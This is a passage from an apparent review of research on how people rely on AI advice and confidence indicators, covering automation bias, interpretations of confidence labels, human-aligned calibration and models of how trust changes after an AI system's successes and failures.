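The person accepted the model's answer in 20 of the 30 cases where only the model was right, and rejected it in 5 of the 10 cases where only the person was right at first. Alone, the person was right 60 times and the model 80 times. With the model's advice, the person was right 75 times, which is better than working alone but worse than accepting every answer from the model. Fully appropriate reliance would have given 90 right answers. Raees and Papangelis warn that the accuracy of person and model together is not enough to measure reliance.

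The person would have to judge both answers well to reach 90. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) stress that appropriate reliance requires people to judge their own performance accurately.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues used the before-and-after design with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. They scripted the advice, which was right half the time and came with high, medium or low confidence. Confidence matched correctness in 8 puzzles (high for right advice, low for wrong advice) and was reversed in 7.

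| | Confidence matched the result | Confidence did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by how often they kept it. Conservatism bias is how often people with a wrong answer stayed wrong despite right advice, divided by how often they switched. A value above 1 means the harmful reaction was more common. When right advice came with low confidence, most people who had a wrong answer rejected the advice.

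If a person and a model agree from the start, the person's final answer cannot show whether they relied on the model. Fregosi and colleagues therefore also counted reliance as appropriate if people became more confident when both were right, or less confident when both were wrong.

The paper calls the matching confidence "calibrated", but a calibrated model also gets some high-confidence answers wrong. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate. Across all 20 puzzles, the labels were almost uninformative, with 8 matches and 7 mismatches, but participants still followed them.

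### What people take "AI confidence" to mean

People can interpret a label such as "85% confident" in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several participants switched between interpretations during the interview.

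The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and entertainment. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People more often looked for information elsewhere or read the chatbot's sources.

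In the third part of the study, 5,151 adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
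- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording that expressed confidence or doubt

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

High confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, so even answers marked as doubtful scored above the midpoint. Trust was at first slightly higher with labels than with percentages, but the differences between indicators were no longer significant once participants knew whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

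The disappearance of the effect is not a strong argument against indicators. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of its chance of being right, but in ordinary use people have to decide before they know. The small size of the first effect is more worrying, though it may partly reflect the design, since participants looked at a single screenshot and had no decision to make.

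Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. However, high confidence had also improved first impressions, so trust may have fallen further simply because it started higher. Cautious indicators can also lead people to reject right advice, as happened in the logic puzzles when the advice came with low confidence.

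### Confidence that people infer

When a system shows no confidence score, people form their own idea of how sure it is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, and guessed how confident each was on a scale from 0 to 100. The speed and accuracy of both were generated from the same data.

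Participants attributed more confidence to fast choices than to slow ones, and more to correct choices (55.3 on average) than to wrong ones (44.6). They also attributed more confidence to the robot (54.2 on average) than to the person (45.7), although the two performed identically. This gap between robot and person remained when the researchers described the machine as a computer algorithm, and when participants judged choices about the populations of two countries. It was not significant when the task was recognising emotions in faces. In an experiment on advice, participants were more willing to change their answer for an algorithm than for a person.

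The last experiment tested whether beliefs about ability cause the difference. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then equally accurate, at about 65%, but participants attributed more confidence to the one with the better record. This inference is reasonable if the record is relevant to the new task, but it misleads people who assume a machine is good at a task without having seen it perform. Speed can mislead too, because a chatbot's response time also depends on the length of its answer and how busy the servers are.

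In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The table compares the AUROC of these estimates with that of the model's own confidence, which participants did not see.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
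|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were right, but readers received little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the models gave only an answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

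The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful was of little use to these participants because they mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better one. A user outside an experiment could look the answer up. The models are also old, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed.

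### When calibrated confidence is not enough

People often have information that the model lacks, so they have to combine the model's confidence with their own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that this can lead to suboptimal decisions even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients, and every right decision counts equally. She has low, medium or high confidence that the treatment will help, then sees the model's confidence. In a version of the researchers' example, the patients form six equal groups, and the table gives the true chance that the treatment will help a patient in each group.

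| Doctor's confidence | Model: 0.4 | Model: 0.5 | Model: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| High | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model is calibrated because the average of the chances in each column equals the model's confidence. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the treatment helps 20% of patients when her confidence is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high.

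The best policy is to treat the three groups whose chance is 0.8, which is right 80% of the time. But when the model's confidence is 0.5, this policy has her treat patients if her own confidence is medium and not if it is high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person would not decide this way, because higher confidence, whether her own or the model's, should never make her less willing to treat. The best policy that meets this condition also treats the high-confidence group whose chance is 0.2, and it is right only 70% of the time.

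The argument concerns a doctor who doesn't have the table and is unlikely to discover such an odd rule from experience. "Rational" therefore has a narrow meaning here, since a doctor who had the table could rationally follow the better policy. The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common.

The proposed remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model's confidence would then equal the true chance for each group, either 0.2 or 0.8, and the doctor could treat whenever it was above 0.5. This makes the model's confidence "human-aligned", meaning that the chance of success never falls as either the model's or the doctor's confidence rises. The system would have to record the doctor's confidence before showing her the model's, and would need enough past cases at every level of her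 confidence.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data from 471 people who did four tasks with a model's advice. Misalignment was almost absent when people identified cities from photographs, and more common when they dated paintings, detected sarcasm or guessed people's incomes. The cities task was also the only one in which people with advice outperformed the model alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the reason.

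*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that varied alignment directly, using a card game with 703 players. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated model's confidence. Biasing which cards the players saw changed the alignment. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. However, model and player also disagreed less often in the poorly aligned group, which left fewer chances to correct a mistake.

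To test the remedy, another group played with cards biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but with recalibrated confidence. Recalibration improved final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this was strong for players whose first guess was already the best one and weak for the others. Recalibration had removed only part of the misalignment, so a better version might improve guesses further.

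### How trust changes after successes and errors

People who use a system repeatedly also learn from its record. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) models a person's trust as a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $t$. A success adds $w_s$ to $\alpha$ and a failure adds $w_f$ to $\beta$, whereas each answer in a track record adds 1. The weights differ from person to person, but for most people a failure counts for more than a success ($w_f > w_s$).

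Take the weights 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration. A new user with $\alpha = 80$ and $\beta = 20$ has a trust of 0.8, which one failure lowers to 0.53. An experienced user with $\alpha = 800$ and $\beta = 200$ also starts at 0.8 but falls only to 0.76. The number of successes that each needs to return to the original trust $t$ follows from the update rule:

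$$n = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{w_f}{w_s}$$

Both users need 4 × 2.5 = 10 successes to recover, so according to the model, an early error takes no longer to repair, even though it causes a deeper fall. With equal weights, four successes would be enough.

If a system is right with a constant chance $r$, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

For a system that is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.78. Restoring trust to 0.8 after a failure takes ten successes, but the system averages only nine per failure, so trust slowly declines from 0.8 to the lower level. The user may not be underestimating the system, because a trust rating is not necessarily an estimate of the chance of success.

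Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who rated their trust after each of 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones. The model learned from the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. It fitted most participants, but not those whose trust swung up and down throughout or the four who almost always reported very little trust, whatever the drones did.

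The model predicts what people say about their trust, not whether they act on the drones' reports. It also treats high-confidence and low-confidence mistakes the same way. Because old results never lose weight, it predicts that an experienced user will be slow to notice when an update makes a system worse. The forgetting factor that Jøsang and Ismail apply to sellers' ratings would let predicted trust change faster.

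### A number or a range

A system could also show people a distribution over its own reliability, or a range such as "between 57% and 96%". For a single decision with fixed stakes, the range adds nothing to an accurate mean, but it can help a user who has her own evidence about the model. Suppose two models both have an estimated reliability of 0.8, one from Beta(8, 2) and the other from Beta(800, 200), and a user sees each get two answers right and three wrong. The first estimate should fall to 0.67 and the second should barely move, but a user who saw only "80%" for both could not know to revise them differently.

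Research reviewed by Warren and colleagues suggests that showing uncertainty can either help or mislead people. Prabhudesai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that visualising a model's uncertainty could make people slow down and think more carefully. However, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman found in 2020 that plots of inferential uncertainty, which is uncertainty about an average, can mislead readers of scientific results about a treatment's effects. A range for a model's reliability also describes uncertainty about an average. A reader who sees "78% to 82%" might take the narrow range as a sign that the next answer is safe to rely on, although about one answer in five will still be wrong.

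Some evidence also supports showing plain numbers. Fregosi and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people were more inclined to trust a model's advice when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. A range would need an explanation too. Showing the record behind the number, such as "right on 7 of 8 similar questions", would at least make clear what the number refers to and how much evidence supports it.
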